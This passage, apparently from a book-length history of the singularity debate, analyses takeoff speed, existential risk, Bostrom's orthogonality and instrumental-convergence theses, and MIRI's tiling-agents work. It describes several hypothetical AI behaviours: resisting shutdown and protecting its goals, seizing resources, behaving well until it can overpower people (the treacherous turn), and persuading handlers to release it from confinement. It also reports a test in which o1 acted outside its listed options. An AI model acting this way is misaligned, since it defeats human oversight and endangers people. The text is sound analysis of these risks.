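Nobody knew the exponent for AI research in 2008, and Yudkowsky's 2013 paper did not settle it. Many problems in computer science need exponentially more computing for each equal gain, which suggests a low exponent, but the world economy has grown roughly exponentially for decades, which suggests an exponent near 1. Yudkowsky relied on evolutionary history. Evolution did not take ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to modern humans as it had taken to produce *Homo erectus*. This is evidence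 that progress towards human intelligence did not get drastically harder, but it is weak evidence about progress beyond human intelligence, where Good's argument also had a gap.

The exponent also depends on the unit of measurement. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) gives the example of chess programs, whose standard ratings have risen roughly in a straight line. The rating is a logarithm of playing strength, so the programs' odds of beating a fixed opponent have risen exponentially. Yudkowsky wanted each side to write down its curve and say which historical facts would disprove it, but they would also have to agree on what the curve measures.

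### One machine or many

A high exponent does not by itself put one machine in charge. Suppose two developers follow the same exponential curve, with a doubling time of d, and one is ahead by a time s. The leader is then

2^(s/d)

times as capable. A three-month lead makes the leader only 1.2 times as capable if capability doubles every year. The ratio rises to 8 if capability doubles every month and to about 8,000 if it doubles every week. Hanson forecast an economy that doubled every week to month, so if AI improved at that speed, a lead that would hardly matter today could become decisive.

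Hanson's answer depends on rivals being able to copy the leader's improvements. If they can copy each one within a week, a leader that doubles its capability every week is never more than twice as capable as they are. But Yudkowsky pointed out that AIs with very different designs would have less use for each other's improvements, and that developers with different goals would be less willing to share. An AI that took over poorly defended computers could also stop other AIs from using them.

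AI companies have so far developed more as Hanson expected. They hire one another's staff, learn from published research and sell access to their models. But a company that automated its research could use its best system internally and publish nothing for several months, which would prevent much of the copying that Hanson's argument relied on.

### Research for one attempt or for many systems

Yudkowsky argued that the theory of an AI's goals should be finished before anyone starts the machine. His argument depended on a takeoff that was both fast and local. If takeoff were slower, people could make corrections, and a machine with strong rivals would face resistance.

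If many AIs improve together, each needs the others as suppliers and customers, and it matters more whether they have reasons to obey the law. Hanson's approach leads to research on property, contracts and competition among machines. *Robin Hanson Says You're Going to Live* lists his October 2009 post "Prefer Law to Values". In the 2008 debate, he advised anyone who feared a single winner to promote whatever keeps competitors close together, such as shared standards and information leaks.

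This advice conflicts with Yudkowsky's. Publishing an AI design keeps rivals close, but it also helps a careless developer. Suppose ten developers each have a 5 per cent chance of building a machine that goes disastrously wrong. The chance that at least one of them does so is

1 − 0.95^10 ≈ 40%.

If a single bad machine can take over the world, having one careful developer is safer than having ten. If the other nine developers' machines can contain it, having ten protects against a mistake by any one developer and prevents one developer from ruling everyone else.

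This disagreement mattered more than the odds each man gave to a sudden takeover. Even a 1 per cent chance would justify some research on an AI's goals. Hanson agreed that some people should do that research, but he did not think it should be everyone's main response to AI.

### Christiano's slow takeoff

In 2018 the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano argued for a soft takeoff, which he called "slow", without relying on Hanson's historical pattern. By his test, which AI Impacts quotes, a takeoff is slow if world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Such a takeoff would still be extremely fast by ordinary standards, because doubling in four years requires growth of 19 per cent a year and the world economy now grows by about 3 per cent.

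His main argument was that a slightly worse version of a technology is easier to build and usually almost as useful. Weaker AIs will therefore have transformed the world before anyone builds an overwhelmingly powerful one. He considered nuclear weapons the biggest exception to this pattern. He also answered the argument from chimpanzees, saying that evolution did not select them for usefulness or for the ability to do science, whereas engineers will make each AI as useful as they can.

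Yudkowsky later replied that a machine with 95 per cent of the right parts need not have 95 per cent of the effect. An hour before Fermi's team had a critical pile, it had an almost critical one that produced little power. Regulations might also keep useful AI out of most of the economy until an AI was powerful enough to ignore them. Yudkowsky expected growth to remain ordinary until a sudden disaster.

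Christiano's argument is convincing about the technology but weaker about the economy. AI could improve gradually in the laboratory and still have little effect on world output for years, because businesses and governments take time to change. The takeoff might then fail his test even though researchers had plenty of warning. There is some historical support for his view. AI Impacts estimates that world output has doubled without the slower doubling happening first only between 4000 and 3000 BC and, most likely, between 10,000 and 4000 BC. But nobody can measure output that long ago very accurately.

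Hard takeoff and self-improvement also became separate questions in the dispute. According to AISafety.info, Christiano thinks an intelligence explosion is "very likely" and will begin gradually. Yudkowsky now thinks ordinary improvements by human engineers may produce a dangerous jump before AI can improve itself much. For safety research, how AI develops before it becomes dangerous matters more than what the process is called. If weaker systems resemble the dangerous ones, researchers can test their methods and learn from failures, which Yudkowsky's one-attempt approach did not allow.

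Later forecasts covered a wide range of speeds. *What a compute centric framework says about AI takeoff* estimates how long AI would take to go from handling 20 per cent of the economy's cognitive tasks to handling all of them. If such AI arrives by 2100, the paper gives a 10 per cent chance that the transition takes less than three months, a 50 per cent chance that it takes less than three years and an 80 per cent chance that it takes less than ten.

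### Three feedback loops

Hanson and Yudkowsky mostly discussed AI as software, but AI can also help design chips and build chip factories. In *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) treated these as separate feedback loops and asked what would happen if AI automated more of them. The table gives their rough estimates. Effective compute combines the amount of computing with how efficiently the software uses it.

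| Type of explosion | Work that AI automates | Main delay | Chance that progress accelerates | Room to grow in effective compute | Who would hold power |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | AI research | Months to train a model | 50% | 10^12 times | Owners of existing chips and algorithms, perhaps one company |
| AI technology | AI research and chip design | Many months to produce new chips | 75% | 10^18 times | Also the chip supply chain in several countries |
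| Full stack | All of this, plus building and running chip factories | Years to build factories | 90% | 10^23 times | Many countries and industries |

These chances ignore regulation, conflict and other human obstacles, so the overall chance of acceleration is lower. Based on the table, each man could also be right about a different explosion. A software explosion could be fast and local, as Yudkowsky expected, while a full-stack explosion would need miners, builders and manufacturers in many countries, which is closer to Hanson's view. The two explosions might also happen in sequence, with a short burst of software progress that stalls until new factories open.

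The software estimate depends on the exponent that Yudkowsky left open. In a standard model of research, which *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* applies to AI,

dA/dt = δ × L^λ × A^(1 − β).

A is the efficiency of AI software, L is the amount of research labour and δ is a constant. If λ is below 1, researchers partly duplicate one another's work. A positive β means that ideas get harder to find. If AIs do all the research on a fixed stock of chips C, then L = CA, and

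dA/dt = δ × C^λ × A^(1 + λ − β).

The growth rate rises over time if λ is greater than β. Davidson and colleagues cite an estimate that each doubling of research input brings 1.2 doublings of output, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6. In this model, that number is λ/β. If λ is 0.6, the exponent is 1.1 at the central estimate, 0.1 at the bottom of the range and 1.43 at the top. An exponent of 0.1 means almost steady progress, while with either of the other two the model reaches infinity in a finite time. Current evidence cannot rule out either result.

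The delays also change the mathematics, because continuous equations treat each improvement as benefiting the AI immediately, while in practice the AI has to finish a round of work first. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* shows that growth cannot reach infinity in a finite time unless the length of each round shrinks towards zero quickly enough. For example, the curve with p = 2 becomes infinite after ten time units. If the AI can apply its improvements only once per time unit, growth is still explosive but stays finite, reaching 6.1 after ten units and about 16,000 after fifteen.

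Davidson and colleagues think a takeoff within minutes, hours or days is very unlikely, because computing power is limited and training a new model takes about three months. At that pace, an AI that doubled its abilities with each training run would become 16 times as capable in a year. Yudkowsky had imagined a machine that edits its own code, and such a machine might not need long training. But engineers now produce most of a model's abilities through training, so the delay is a serious objection to his original scenario. It is a weaker objection to a takeoff that lasts months, and some improvements made after training take only a day to test.

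### Google DeepMind's two accounts

Recent evidence on takeoff speed comes from Google DeepMind, which reported in October 2026 that AI had not significantly sped up its progress, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). AI wrote most of the company's production code, but people still had to steer or contribute to about 88 per cent of code changes. The company's internal index of AI capability had risen at a steady rate. Its Gemini 4 Argon model scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more computing power and organisational investment.

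On 29 November the *Financial Times* published an interview with Koray Kavukcuoglu, the head of Google DeepMind. He called recursive self-improvement a major factor in both the quality of the company's new models and the pace of their release, according to Faisal (2026), in *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself*. Google had released four Gemini 4 models between 13 October and 18 November. AI systems were helping to design, tune and debug their successors and to generate training data for them. Kavukcuoglu did not claim that this process ran by itself, and said people would continue to oversee it. Faridi (2026), in *Google DeepMind Chief Koray Kavukcuoglu Credits Recursive Self-Improvement For Latest AI Capability*, reports that he also thought the process had improved the company's position among its rivals.

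Both accounts could be accurate. Suppose coding takes up 30 per cent of the time needed for an advance, and AI makes it ten times faster. The other 70 per cent takes as long as before, so the total falls to

0.70 + 0.03 = 0.73

of the original time, and research becomes only 1.37 times as fast. If new ideas are also getting harder to find, a gain of that size might do no more than keep progress on its old trend. AI would then be a major factor in the results even though the index showed no acceleration.

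The October report deserves more weight than Kavukcuoglu's interview because it included measurements, while he was discussing products his company was selling. The release dates add little evidence, since a company can develop several versions of a model together and release them one after another. But the report came before most of the Gemini 4 releases, so we cannot use it to judge whether progress sped up afterwards.

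Both accounts fit badly with Yudkowsky's claim that self-improvement would be either flat or explosive. AI is doing a substantial part of the work on its successors, and progress so far has been neither flat nor explosive. Yudkowsky could answer that AI is still below the threshold because people direct most of the work. Hanson can point to a large organisation combining many small improvements, much as he expected, but this does not show what will happen when people are no longer needed.

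METR's time horizons do not settle the question either, because they measure which tasks AI can complete, not how much it contributed to building the next model. Even clear acceleration would leave the outcome uncertain. If some measure of intelligence grew by 10 per cent one month, 20 per cent the next, 30 per cent the month after, and so on, it would eventually grow extremely fast but would not become infinite by any particular date. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* therefore suggests that governments require leading AI companies to report how long each round of improvement takes, especially for the main stages of training.

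## Bostrom and Omohundro: machine takeover as the danger

The speed of a takeoff does not determine whether it will go well. During the 2000s, Bostrom and the computer scientist Steve Omohundro tried to explain why a machine with no ill will toward people might still take control of the future. Their answer presented the singularity as a disaster to prevent rather than an event to reach or forecast.

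### Existential risk

Bostrom came to the subject as a transhumanist. According to The New Yorker's *The Philosopher of Doomsday*, he joined a movement that expected technology to bring about "a moment of epochal transformation known as the Singularity". His own early contribution was a category of disaster. Bostrom (2002), in *Existential Risks*, used "existential risk" for anything that could wipe out the intelligent life that began on Earth "or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". He divided such disasters into four kinds:

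- *Bangs.* An accident or a deliberate act suddenly causes extinction.
- *Crunches.* People survive but never become posthuman, by which he meant beings with far greater abilities and much longer lives.
- *Shrieks.* Posthumans appear, but they achieve only a narrow part of what is possible and desirable.
- *Whimpers.* A posthuman civilisation gradually and irreversibly loses almost everything we value.

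Bostrom's list still reflects his transhumanism. He would have counted a world that permanently gave up human enhancement as an existential disaster, even if everyone in it was content. He ranked the bangs roughly by probability and put "badly programmed superintelligence" fourth, after the misuse of nanotechnology, nuclear war and the shutdown of a computer simulation in which we might be living.

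Bostrom also argued that people cannot manage existential risks by trial and error, because nobody would get a chance to learn from a mistake. They have to foresee the danger and pay to prevent it before it harms anyone. This gave researchers a reason to work on the safety of machines that did not exist yet.

### The paperclip machine

A year later, in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Bostrom gave the paperclip example that people now associate with him. A well-meaning team makes a serious mistake in a superintelligence's goals, and the superintelligence ends up aiming only to make as many paperclips as possible. It resists every attempt to change that aim and turns first the Earth and then growing parts of space into paperclip factories.

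Some rough numbers show why it would not settle for running an ordinary business. Suppose a factory that cooperates with people can make a billion paperclips a year for a thousand years, or 10^12 in all. The Earth contains about 2 × 10^24 kilograms of iron, enough for 2 × 10^27 paperclips of one gram each. If a failed attempt to seize the planet produces no paperclips, the machine does better by trying whenever its chance of success, p, satisfies

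p × 2 × 10^27 > 10^12, or p > 5 × 10^-16.

The machine does not hate anyone, but it has a goal with no upper limit and places no value on anything else. Its calculation therefore leaves out the loss of humanity, and even a one in two quadrillion chance of furthering its goal is enough reason to take over.

Bostrom still recommended building superintelligence "with great care, as soon as possible". He thought someone would probably build it sooner or later, and that a good one could protect people from weapons made with nanotechnology. Let n be the chance that nanotechnology destroys humanity and s the chance that superintelligence does. People survive both with probability (1 − n)(1 − s) if nanotechnology comes first, but with the higher probability 1 − s if superintelligence comes first and removes the danger from nanotechnology.

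The two parts of this advice conflict if haste makes s larger. With n at 10 per cent and s at 20 per cent, the chance of survival is 72 per cent if nanotechnology comes first and 80 per cent if superintelligence does. But if hurrying raises s above 28 per cent, it is better to go slowly and face nanotechnology first. In 2000, Yudkowsky had also wanted superintelligence to come before nanotechnology, because he trusted a superintelligence to be moral. Bostrom did not assume this, so he had less reason to hurry.

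### Any goal with any intelligence

In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) argued that almost any level of intelligence can in principle go with almost any final goal, meaning a goal that an agent pursues for its own sake. He called this the orthogonality thesis. If it is true, a superintelligence might care only about counting the grains of sand on the Philippine island of Boracay. The thesis was his answer to the common objection that a mind clever enough to take apart a planet would see that making paperclips is pointless.

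Bostrom used "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. He borrowed an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, about a man who cares about his future pain except when it will fall on a Tuesday. This man could be excellent at planning even if we might call him irrational. For example, he would book his surgery for a Tuesday and go without anaesthetic if that saved him money.

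Some philosophers think that anyone who fully understands a moral truth must feel moved to act on it. Bostrom replied that a machine might have other, stronger desires, might never form the moral belief, or might have nothing like our beliefs and desires. He allowed some minor exceptions. For example, a mind that urgently wants to be stupid will not stay intelligent for long, and a very simple system has no room for complicated goals.

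The orthogonality thesis is convincing, but it implies only that a machine could have a terrible goal, not that it is likely to. Bostrom needed to claim separately that a machine that only calculates digits of pi is probably easier to build than one that shares human values. This was reasonable if programmers had to write the goal in code. It is less clear for language models, which learn a great deal about human values from human writing, although a model can learn what people value without adopting those values as its goals.

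### Different goals, similar means

Even a machine with a harmless-sounding goal may have reasons to do harmful things. Omohundro (2007), in *The Basic AI Drives*, argued that sufficiently advanced AI of any design will have certain "drives", or tendencies that appear unless its designers counteract them. In March 2008 he presented the argument in Memphis, at the first conference on artificial general intelligence. As the transcript Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, records, he asked his audience to imagine a robot that only wants to play chess:

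- If someone turns it off, it plays no more chess, so it has a reason to stop them.
- If someone gives it a different goal, it will play less chess, so it has a reason to protect its goal.
- If it improves its own software, it will play better in every later game. It will treat any barrier to doing so as a problem to solve.
- More computers and energy would let it play more and better chess, and it does not care whom it hurts to get them.

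He said it would behave like "a human sociopath obsessed with playing chess". In *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, Omohundro (2016) later recalled that his nine-year-old nephew had no trouble with the argument about being turned off, while some audience members stood up, red in the face, to dispute it.

The nephew was right about the logic, but how strongly it applies depends on the robot's goal and on how much it expects to gain by resisting. Suppose the robot expects to play 10,000 more games if it stays on. If a way of resisting has a one in ten chance of working and takes as much effort as 100 games, the expected gain is 900 games. But if the robot's only goal is to finish its current game, it has no reason to resist once that game is over. And if its goal is for more chess to be played, by anyone, it might favor being replaced by a robot that plays faster.

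Bostrom built such conditions into his own version, the instrumental convergence thesis. He claimed that some means are useful for a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. The five he named were survival, keeping the same final goals, better thinking, better technology and more resources. He disliked the word "drive" because it suggests an urge, and people can pursue a means without one, as when they file tax returns to avoid trouble.

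Bostrom thought keeping the same goals was more basic than survival, because a program can delete one copy of itself and carry on through another. He also listed reasons for an agent to change its goals. For example, it might adopt the goal of keeping its promises and let others inspect the change, so that they would trust it enough to make deals.

A machine with a limited goal may still have a reason to gather resources. Bostrom imagined a machine that has to make exactly 32 paperclips. Once it has made them, it might be 99.9 per cent sure that it has counted correctly and that every paperclip meets the specification. It can still raise that confidence by up to 0.1 percentage points by checking again and by building better instruments to check with. It never has a reason to stop unless checking lowers its score in some other way. A partial remedy might be to make the use of resources count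 against the machine's score, but designers would then have to measure every kind of resource it might use.

### From a bad goal to a takeover

The argument for takeover requires a machine powerful enough to succeed, in addition to these two theses. Even if both are true, a chess robot that cannot leave the table is not dangerous. Bostrom expected the first superintelligence to be so far ahead that nobody could stop it. He used the word "singleton" for an agent that has no serious rivals and can decide what happens in the whole world.

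He admitted that a newcomer may gain little by expanding if other agents already hold most of the resources, and he wrote that people did not yet fully understand how a superintelligence would behave if it suspected it had powerful competitors. The conclusion that one machine takes over therefore depends on the fast, local takeoff that Hanson disputed. Several machines might still take over together, but someone would have to explain why they would cooperate against people.

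A machine with dangerous goals may have reason to behave well until it is strong enough to overpower humanity. Bostrom imagined a machine whose goal is to calculate digits of pi, and which cooperates because this gets it more computers. Once it expects to calculate more digits by destroying humanity, its behaviour takes "a sinister turn". This limits what developers can learn from testing a machine's behaviour. If one machine in ten has dangerous goals, and dangerous machines pass the test as often as safe ones, then one in ten of the machines that pass is dangerous.

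### The two tasks in *Superintelligence*

Bostrom (2014), in *Superintelligence*, gave up the word "singularity". He complained that writers had used it "in many disparate senses" and that it had picked up utopian associations, most of them irrelevant to his argument. He kept the intelligence explosion and set aside forecasts based on growth curves. He also quoted Good's famous paragraph in full, including the condition that the machine be docile. Good had left that condition undeveloped, and much of the book is about it.

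The book set researchers two tasks, limiting what a superintelligence can do and choosing its goals. Both appear in a simpler form in the 2003 paper, where Bostrom doubted that confinement would work, because even a machine that can only exchange text with its handlers might talk them into releasing it. As preliminary evidence, he cited role-playing experiments in which Yudkowsky played a confined AI and persuaded people to let it out.

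Choosing the right goal could make a machine safe for longer. A machine whose goal is to help people will not change that goal, because doing so would help people less. For this reason, Bostrom recommended giving a superintelligence one explicit top goal. But the paperclip machine would keep its goal for the same reason, so a mistake in choosing the goal would be permanent.

IEET, a think tank with transhumanist roots, published a summary of the book that lists three ways Bostrom thought the choice of goal could go badly wrong. In "perverse instantiation" the machine achieves a harmless-looking goal in a way its programmers would hate, as with Yudkowsky's tiny smiley faces. In "infrastructure profusion" it covers the world with equipment that serves its goal, like the paperclip factories. In "mind crime" it harms conscious beings that exist only inside it, such as simulated people it creates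 and deletes to study human psychology.

### What the new definition added and dropped

The word "singularity" had appeared mostly on websites and mailing lists and in popular books, whereas Bostrom published in a philosophy journal and with Oxford University Press. Musk recommended *Superintelligence* in 2014 and gave $10 million for AI safety research in early 2015. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher Thorstad (2024) says that belief in an intelligence explosion helped move charitable giving from global health towards preventing AI catastrophe.

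The new vocabulary also made clear what counts as failure. A singularity that killed everyone would still meet Vinge's definition, and Yudkowsky's plan of 2000 did not define that outcome as failure if the machine survived. Bostrom's later paper *Existential Risk* turned his category of existential risk into a rule for choosing between actions, called "maxipok", which is to maximise the chance of avoiding existential catastrophe. If one policy gives a 90 per cent chance of avoiding it and another gives 89 per cent along with much faster medical progress, the rule favours the first.

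This is useful for comparing safety projects, but it leaves out most of the hopes that had drawn people to the singularity. In 2003 Bostrom still listed uploading and the revival of cryonics patients among the things a superintelligence might achieve. *Superintelligence* discusses brain emulation and biological enhancement as possible paths, but it is mainly about how people can control a machine. The sociologist Steve Fuller complained in an essay for IEET that Bostrom treated risk "as a threat rather than as an opportunity", which Fuller thought was inconsistent with transhumanism.

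Fuller also thought a disaster that killed a large part of humanity was much more likely than one that killed everyone. Bostrom's 2002 paper classified such a disaster as "endurable" because humanity could recover from it. Bostrom put a Nazi-style empire lasting ten years in the same category, but stressed that this did not make it acceptable. Someone who works only on existential risks may therefore neglect mass unemployment, a ten-year dictatorship that relies on AI surveillance, or a slow loss of human influence that nobody can yet call permanent. Bostrom's "whimpers" covered slow decline, but the paperclip machine got far more attention.

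### Thorstad's case against explosive growth

Thorstad accepts, for the sake of argument, that machines may approach human intelligence. He denies that there is good evidence for what the argument needs next, a long period of accelerating growth that leaves machines far more intelligent than people. His most specific criticism concerns a formula from *Superintelligence*:

rate of improvement = optimisation power / recalcitrance.

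Optimisation power is the skilled effort that goes into improving the machine, and recalcitrance is how much effort each improvement takes. If the machine does its own design work, so that optimisation power grows in proportion to its intelligence, I, then recalcitrance determines how fast I grows.

| Recalcitrance as intelligence rises | Equation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Falls in proportion (1/I) | dI/dt = kI² | Infinite in a finite time |
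| Stays the same | dI/dt = kI | Exponential growth |
| Rises in proportion (I) | dI/dt = k | Steady growth |

Bostrom illustrated the first case with Moore's law. If computers double in capacity every 18 months while researchers put in the same effort, each unit of improvement must take less effort than the last. Thorstad answers that the research needed to double the capacity of chips rose eighteenfold between 1971 and 2014. He also doubts that better chips bring equal gains in intelligence. The number of transistors on a leading chip grew by a factor of 33 million between 1972 and 2022, but few people would say that computers became 33 million times as intelligent.

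Thorstad also warns against extending a steep curve. In 1960, the physicist Heinz von Foerster and colleagues fitted a curve to the growth of the world's population and found that the curve became infinite in 2026. The actual population in 2026 is about 8.3 billion.

He is right that Moore's law does not support Bostrom's assumption, but he goes too far when he writes that it should be uncontroversial that the singularity hypothesis is false. He argues that exponential growth in computing has brought at best linear growth in performance, and invites his opponents to name a plausible measure that shows otherwise. METR's time horizons, which have grown exponentially, are a reasonable candidate. But they do not support Bostrom's formula either, because companies have also spent far more on chips and researchers, so we cannot tell from the trend whether improvement is getting easier.

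Thorstad thinks the argument for takeover faces three problems if growth is slower than Bostrom expected. Rivals and governments have more time to react, weaker machines may be unable to destroy humanity, and people have less reason to act now on a distant danger. The first two problems are serious, but the third is much weaker now because AI has advanced quickly under human engineers without an intelligence explosion.

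### Do trained systems have fixed goals?

Omohundro and Bostrom reasoned about agents with a definite goal that governs everything they do. Philosophical Disquisitions' *Bostrom on Superintelligence (1)* (2014) points out that Bostrom relies on stable, overriding final goals when he defends the orthogonality thesis. Bostrom argued only that a machine could have such goals, and he had noted in 2003 that people often have no identifiable top goal. Developers do not write a top goal into a language model either, and the model's behaviour can change a great deal with its instructions.

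Omohundro argued that machines would acquire consistent goals anyway. Suppose someone prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis. If they will pay $10 for each move to a city they prefer, they can spend $30 and end up where they started. A machine that examines itself would notice and remove such weaknesses until it acted as if it had a single numerical score for every outcome. Bostrom was more cautious, observing that an agent loses little from inconsistency if it does not expect to meet anyone who will exploit it, and that making its beliefs consistent also takes effort. There may be some pressure towards consistent goals, but nobody has shown that it is strong enough to turn a chatbot into a machine that pursues a single goal, such as making paperclips.

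Responsible Intelligent Systems' *The fantasies around "basic AI drives"* (2018) objects that a program's goal has meaning only within the set of options its programmers let it search. A chess program chooses among legal moves, which don't include disabling its off switch. This is a good answer to Omohundro's claim for ordinary chess programs, but companies now give AI agents access to whole computers. In one test, OpenAI's o1 model had to retrieve files by breaking into computer systems, but the testers had forgotten to start one of the servers. Although nobody had listed starting the server among its options, the model found an open port, started the server itself and finished the task.

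### *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*

The o1 example comes from the 2025 book in which Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, restated the case for a general audience. It became a *New York Times* bestseller with an endorsement from Ben Bernanke, the former head of the US Federal Reserve, as 80,000 Hours' *If someone builds it, does everyone die?* (2026) notes. They claim that if anyone builds a superintelligence with methods like today's, everyone on Earth will die. AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025) sets out their reasoning:

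1. Engineers grow AI systems instead of designing them. Training adjusts billions of numbers until the outputs are good, and nobody can read a system's aims from the numbers.
2. Training rewards behaviour, so it may instil an aim that only happened to produce that behaviour. Evolution favoured ancestors who found energy-rich food, but it gave them a taste for sweetness, and their descendants invented sucralose, which is sweet and contains no energy.
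3. A superintelligence would pursue its strange aims with whatever resources it could get. People destroy the orangutans' forests without wishing orangutans any harm.
4. It would win any conflict, though nobody can say how, as with a strong chess program playing a weak opponent.

Bostrom's paperclip machine has a goal that its programmers gave it by mistake. In the new version nobody chooses the goal, so wording it more carefully would not help. The fourth step also changes how Yudkowsky treats unpredictability. Vinge saw it as a reason to doubt that anyone could plan, whereas Yudkowsky and Soares treat it as part of the danger and still confidently predict the outcome.

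Kraus (2025), in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, doubts the comparison with evolution. AI companies can supervise training, pause it to run tests and change the conditions when something goes wrong, whereas no engineer did this for natural selection. Yudkowsky and Soares could answer that tests help only if they reveal the aims behind good behaviour, which is the problem Bostrom calls the treacherous turn. The difficulty is real, but developers have an advantage over natural selection because they can look for hidden aims, even if imperfectly.

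Kraus also questions whether a hostile AI would succeed. Companies could use cheaper models to monitor it, and there might be billions of other capable AIs by then, some of them on humanity's side. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that people would not know how to steer those AIs either, so they might cooperate with each other and leave people out. They add that even an AI about as clever as a moderate human genius could win, because it could copy itself immediately and think much faster than people. If they are right, Thorstad's criticism matters less, since this version of the takeover argument does not depend on an intelligence explosion. It does require the copies to share a goal and escape notice while people could still stop them.

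The book's fictional AI, Sable, can solve the Riemann hypothesis as soon as it finishes training. Its world has no meaningful AI regulation, and its makers do no real safety testing. Kraus found this scenario implausible. A real proof came in November 2026, with the help of AI, and no takeover followed. Great mathematical ability evidently does not give an AI the rest of Sable's powers, though we can infer little from this about a system that has them.

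Yudkowsky once told a journalist that he had a 99.5 per cent chance of dying because of AI. Kraus's three questions show how much this requires. Alignment must prove too hard, the AI must win, and nothing that happens beforehand must prevent the disaster. To reach 99.5 per cent, each of these needs a probability of about 99.8 per cent, given the ones before it. At 80 per cent each, the result is

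0.8³ ≈ 51%.

That would still be an enormous risk, and it would justify drastic measures even if no one were sure of the outcome. Yudkowsky and Soares want an international treaty that monitors most advanced AI chips and shuts down research that could lead to superintelligence. Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review* contrasts them with "incrementalists", who prefer a moderate message that keeps companies and governments listening. MIRI's staff think the public will respond better to a blunt message.

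Kraus would rather use each generation of AI to help make the next one safe. Yudkowsky and Soares object that researchers can safely test only an AI too weak to kill everyone, so the first AI strong enough to do so will also be the first real test. This is the 2001 requirement to "get it right the first time." How strong the argument is still depends on whether AI abilities jump suddenly past the danger point.

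## The research agenda of 2013 to 2017: agents that rewrite themselves

If the first superintelligent machine is also the first real test of its design, its makers need a reason other than test results to trust it. From late 2012, Yudkowsky and a few collaborators looked for that reason in mathematical proof.

The Singularity Institute's *Strategic Plan* (2011) takes the intelligence explosion as its premise. The institute's first strategy was to solve open problems in Friendly AI theory, starting with working out what they were. But in August 2011 it was still busy running LessWrong, teaching courses in rational thinking and organising the Singularity Summit, an annual conference with about 1,000 attendees. Yudkowsky was writing books on rationality and planned to return to research afterwards.

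The institute intended to expand the Summit, which was starting to make a profit. Sixteen months later, the institute handed the conference to Singularity University and agreed to give up its own name. It also passed the courses to a new organisation, the Center for Applied Rationality. The institute, now called MIRI, described the result as "a singular focus on research". It kept the exact wording of its mission, but had chosen the new name after market research in which researchers said they could feel awkward working for an organisation whose name sounded narrow or "partisan".

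The institute turned to mathematics before it changed its name, so the new name did not cause the shift, though giving up the conference probably made it easier. MIRI (2013) dates its first workshop on logic, probability and reflection to 11–18 November 2012. The four participants were Yudkowsky, Christiano, and Marcello Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász of Google. Since 2011 the institute had also wanted to hand over its rationality courses to free its staff for research.

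### One agent and one successor

Yudkowsky's seed AI was supposed to reach superintelligence by rewriting itself many times. Its makers might check the goals of the first version, but they could not check every later one, so each version would have to make sure that the next had the same goals. *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI* (Yudkowsky and Herreshoff, 2013) treated each rewrite as the construction of a new agent. It called an agent "tiling" if the agent would approve the construction of agents very like itself, goals included, so that the pattern repeats like tiles on a floor.

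Suppose an agent called Parent runs a reactor. It follows one rule, which is to take an action only after proving, from a fixed set of axioms T, that the action is safe. Parent now considers handing the reactor to Child, a faster agent with the same rule and the same axioms. Building Child is an action too, so Parent must first prove that it is safe. The obvious argument has three steps:

1. Child acts only when it has proved from T that the action is safe.
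2. Whatever T proves is true.
3. Therefore everything Child does is safe.

Parent can establish the first step by reading Child's code. The second step is the problem. If □φ means "T proves φ", Parent needs T to prove

□φ → φ

for every statement φ about what is safe. The logician Martin Löb showed in 1955 that if T proves □φ → φ, then T also proves φ itself. In other words, T can vouch for its own proof of a statement only if it already proves that statement.

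The simplest case is the false statement 0 = 1. Any reasonable T proves that 0 does not equal 1. If T also proved "if T proves 0 = 1, then 0 = 1", it could prove that it never proves 0 = 1, and so prove its own consistency. Kurt Gödel showed in 1931 that no consistent system strong enough for arithmetic can prove its own consistency.

For the reactor, let φ be "opening valve 7 is safe". Parent can rely on a future proof of φ by Child only if T already proves φ, so Parent would have to find that proof itself, and do the same for every other action Child might take. But if Parent could work out everything Child will do, Child would be no smarter than Parent. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff called this observation the "Vingean principle", after Vinge's claim that people cannot predict minds smarter than their own. They required any solution to allow for this unpredictability, which Vinge had seen as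 an obstacle to planning.

Parent cannot solve the problem by assuming that everything T proves is true. If a system proves □φ → φ for every φ, then by Löb's theorem it proves every φ, including "opening all the valves at once is safe".

Parent could instead use stronger axioms than Child. Let T₁ be T plus the assumption that whatever T proves is true. If Parent uses T₁, it can approve a Child that uses T. But Child has weaker axioms, so it cannot approve a copy of itself in the same way. An agent that starts with 1,000 layers of such assumptions loses one with each rewrite and has none left after 1,000 rewrites. A seed AI would then lose its ability to trust its successors while its other abilities grew.

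This problem depends heavily on how the singularity is defined. If people design every new AI and test it before use, no machine has to prove anything about its successor. In *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, Soares and Fallenstein (2014) thought people would probably build an AI that went on to create or become a superintelligence. The outcome would then depend on how well the first AI reasoned about its own changes. They compared a military drone with an artificial general that has to run a whole war. Engineers might prove that the drone will obey the rules of engagement. The general would be valuable for finding strategies nobody has thought of, so nobody could list and check them in advance.

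But a practical agent would rarely insist on proof. If Parent estimates that the reactor has a 95 per cent chance of staying safe under Parent's control and 99 per cent under Child's, Parent should hand over control, even though it has proved nothing about T. Soares and Fallenstein agreed that real agents would have to reason with probabilities. They still thought a machine might require something close to proof before a dangerous rewrite, just as engineers use formal methods for autopilot software. They also reported that similar obstacles had appeared in early attempts to combine logic with probability.

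*Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) credits Stuart Armstrong with noticing in 2013 that Löb's obstacle does not apply to agents that reason probabilistically. Armstrong did not show that such agents would build successors like themselves. The paper sketches basic results of this kind for agents that choose whatever has the highest expected value. The original obstacle therefore seems to come largely from the demand for proof. But Parent still needs a sound way to arrive at its 99 per cent figure when Child's reasoning is too long for it to follow.

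### The rest of the agenda

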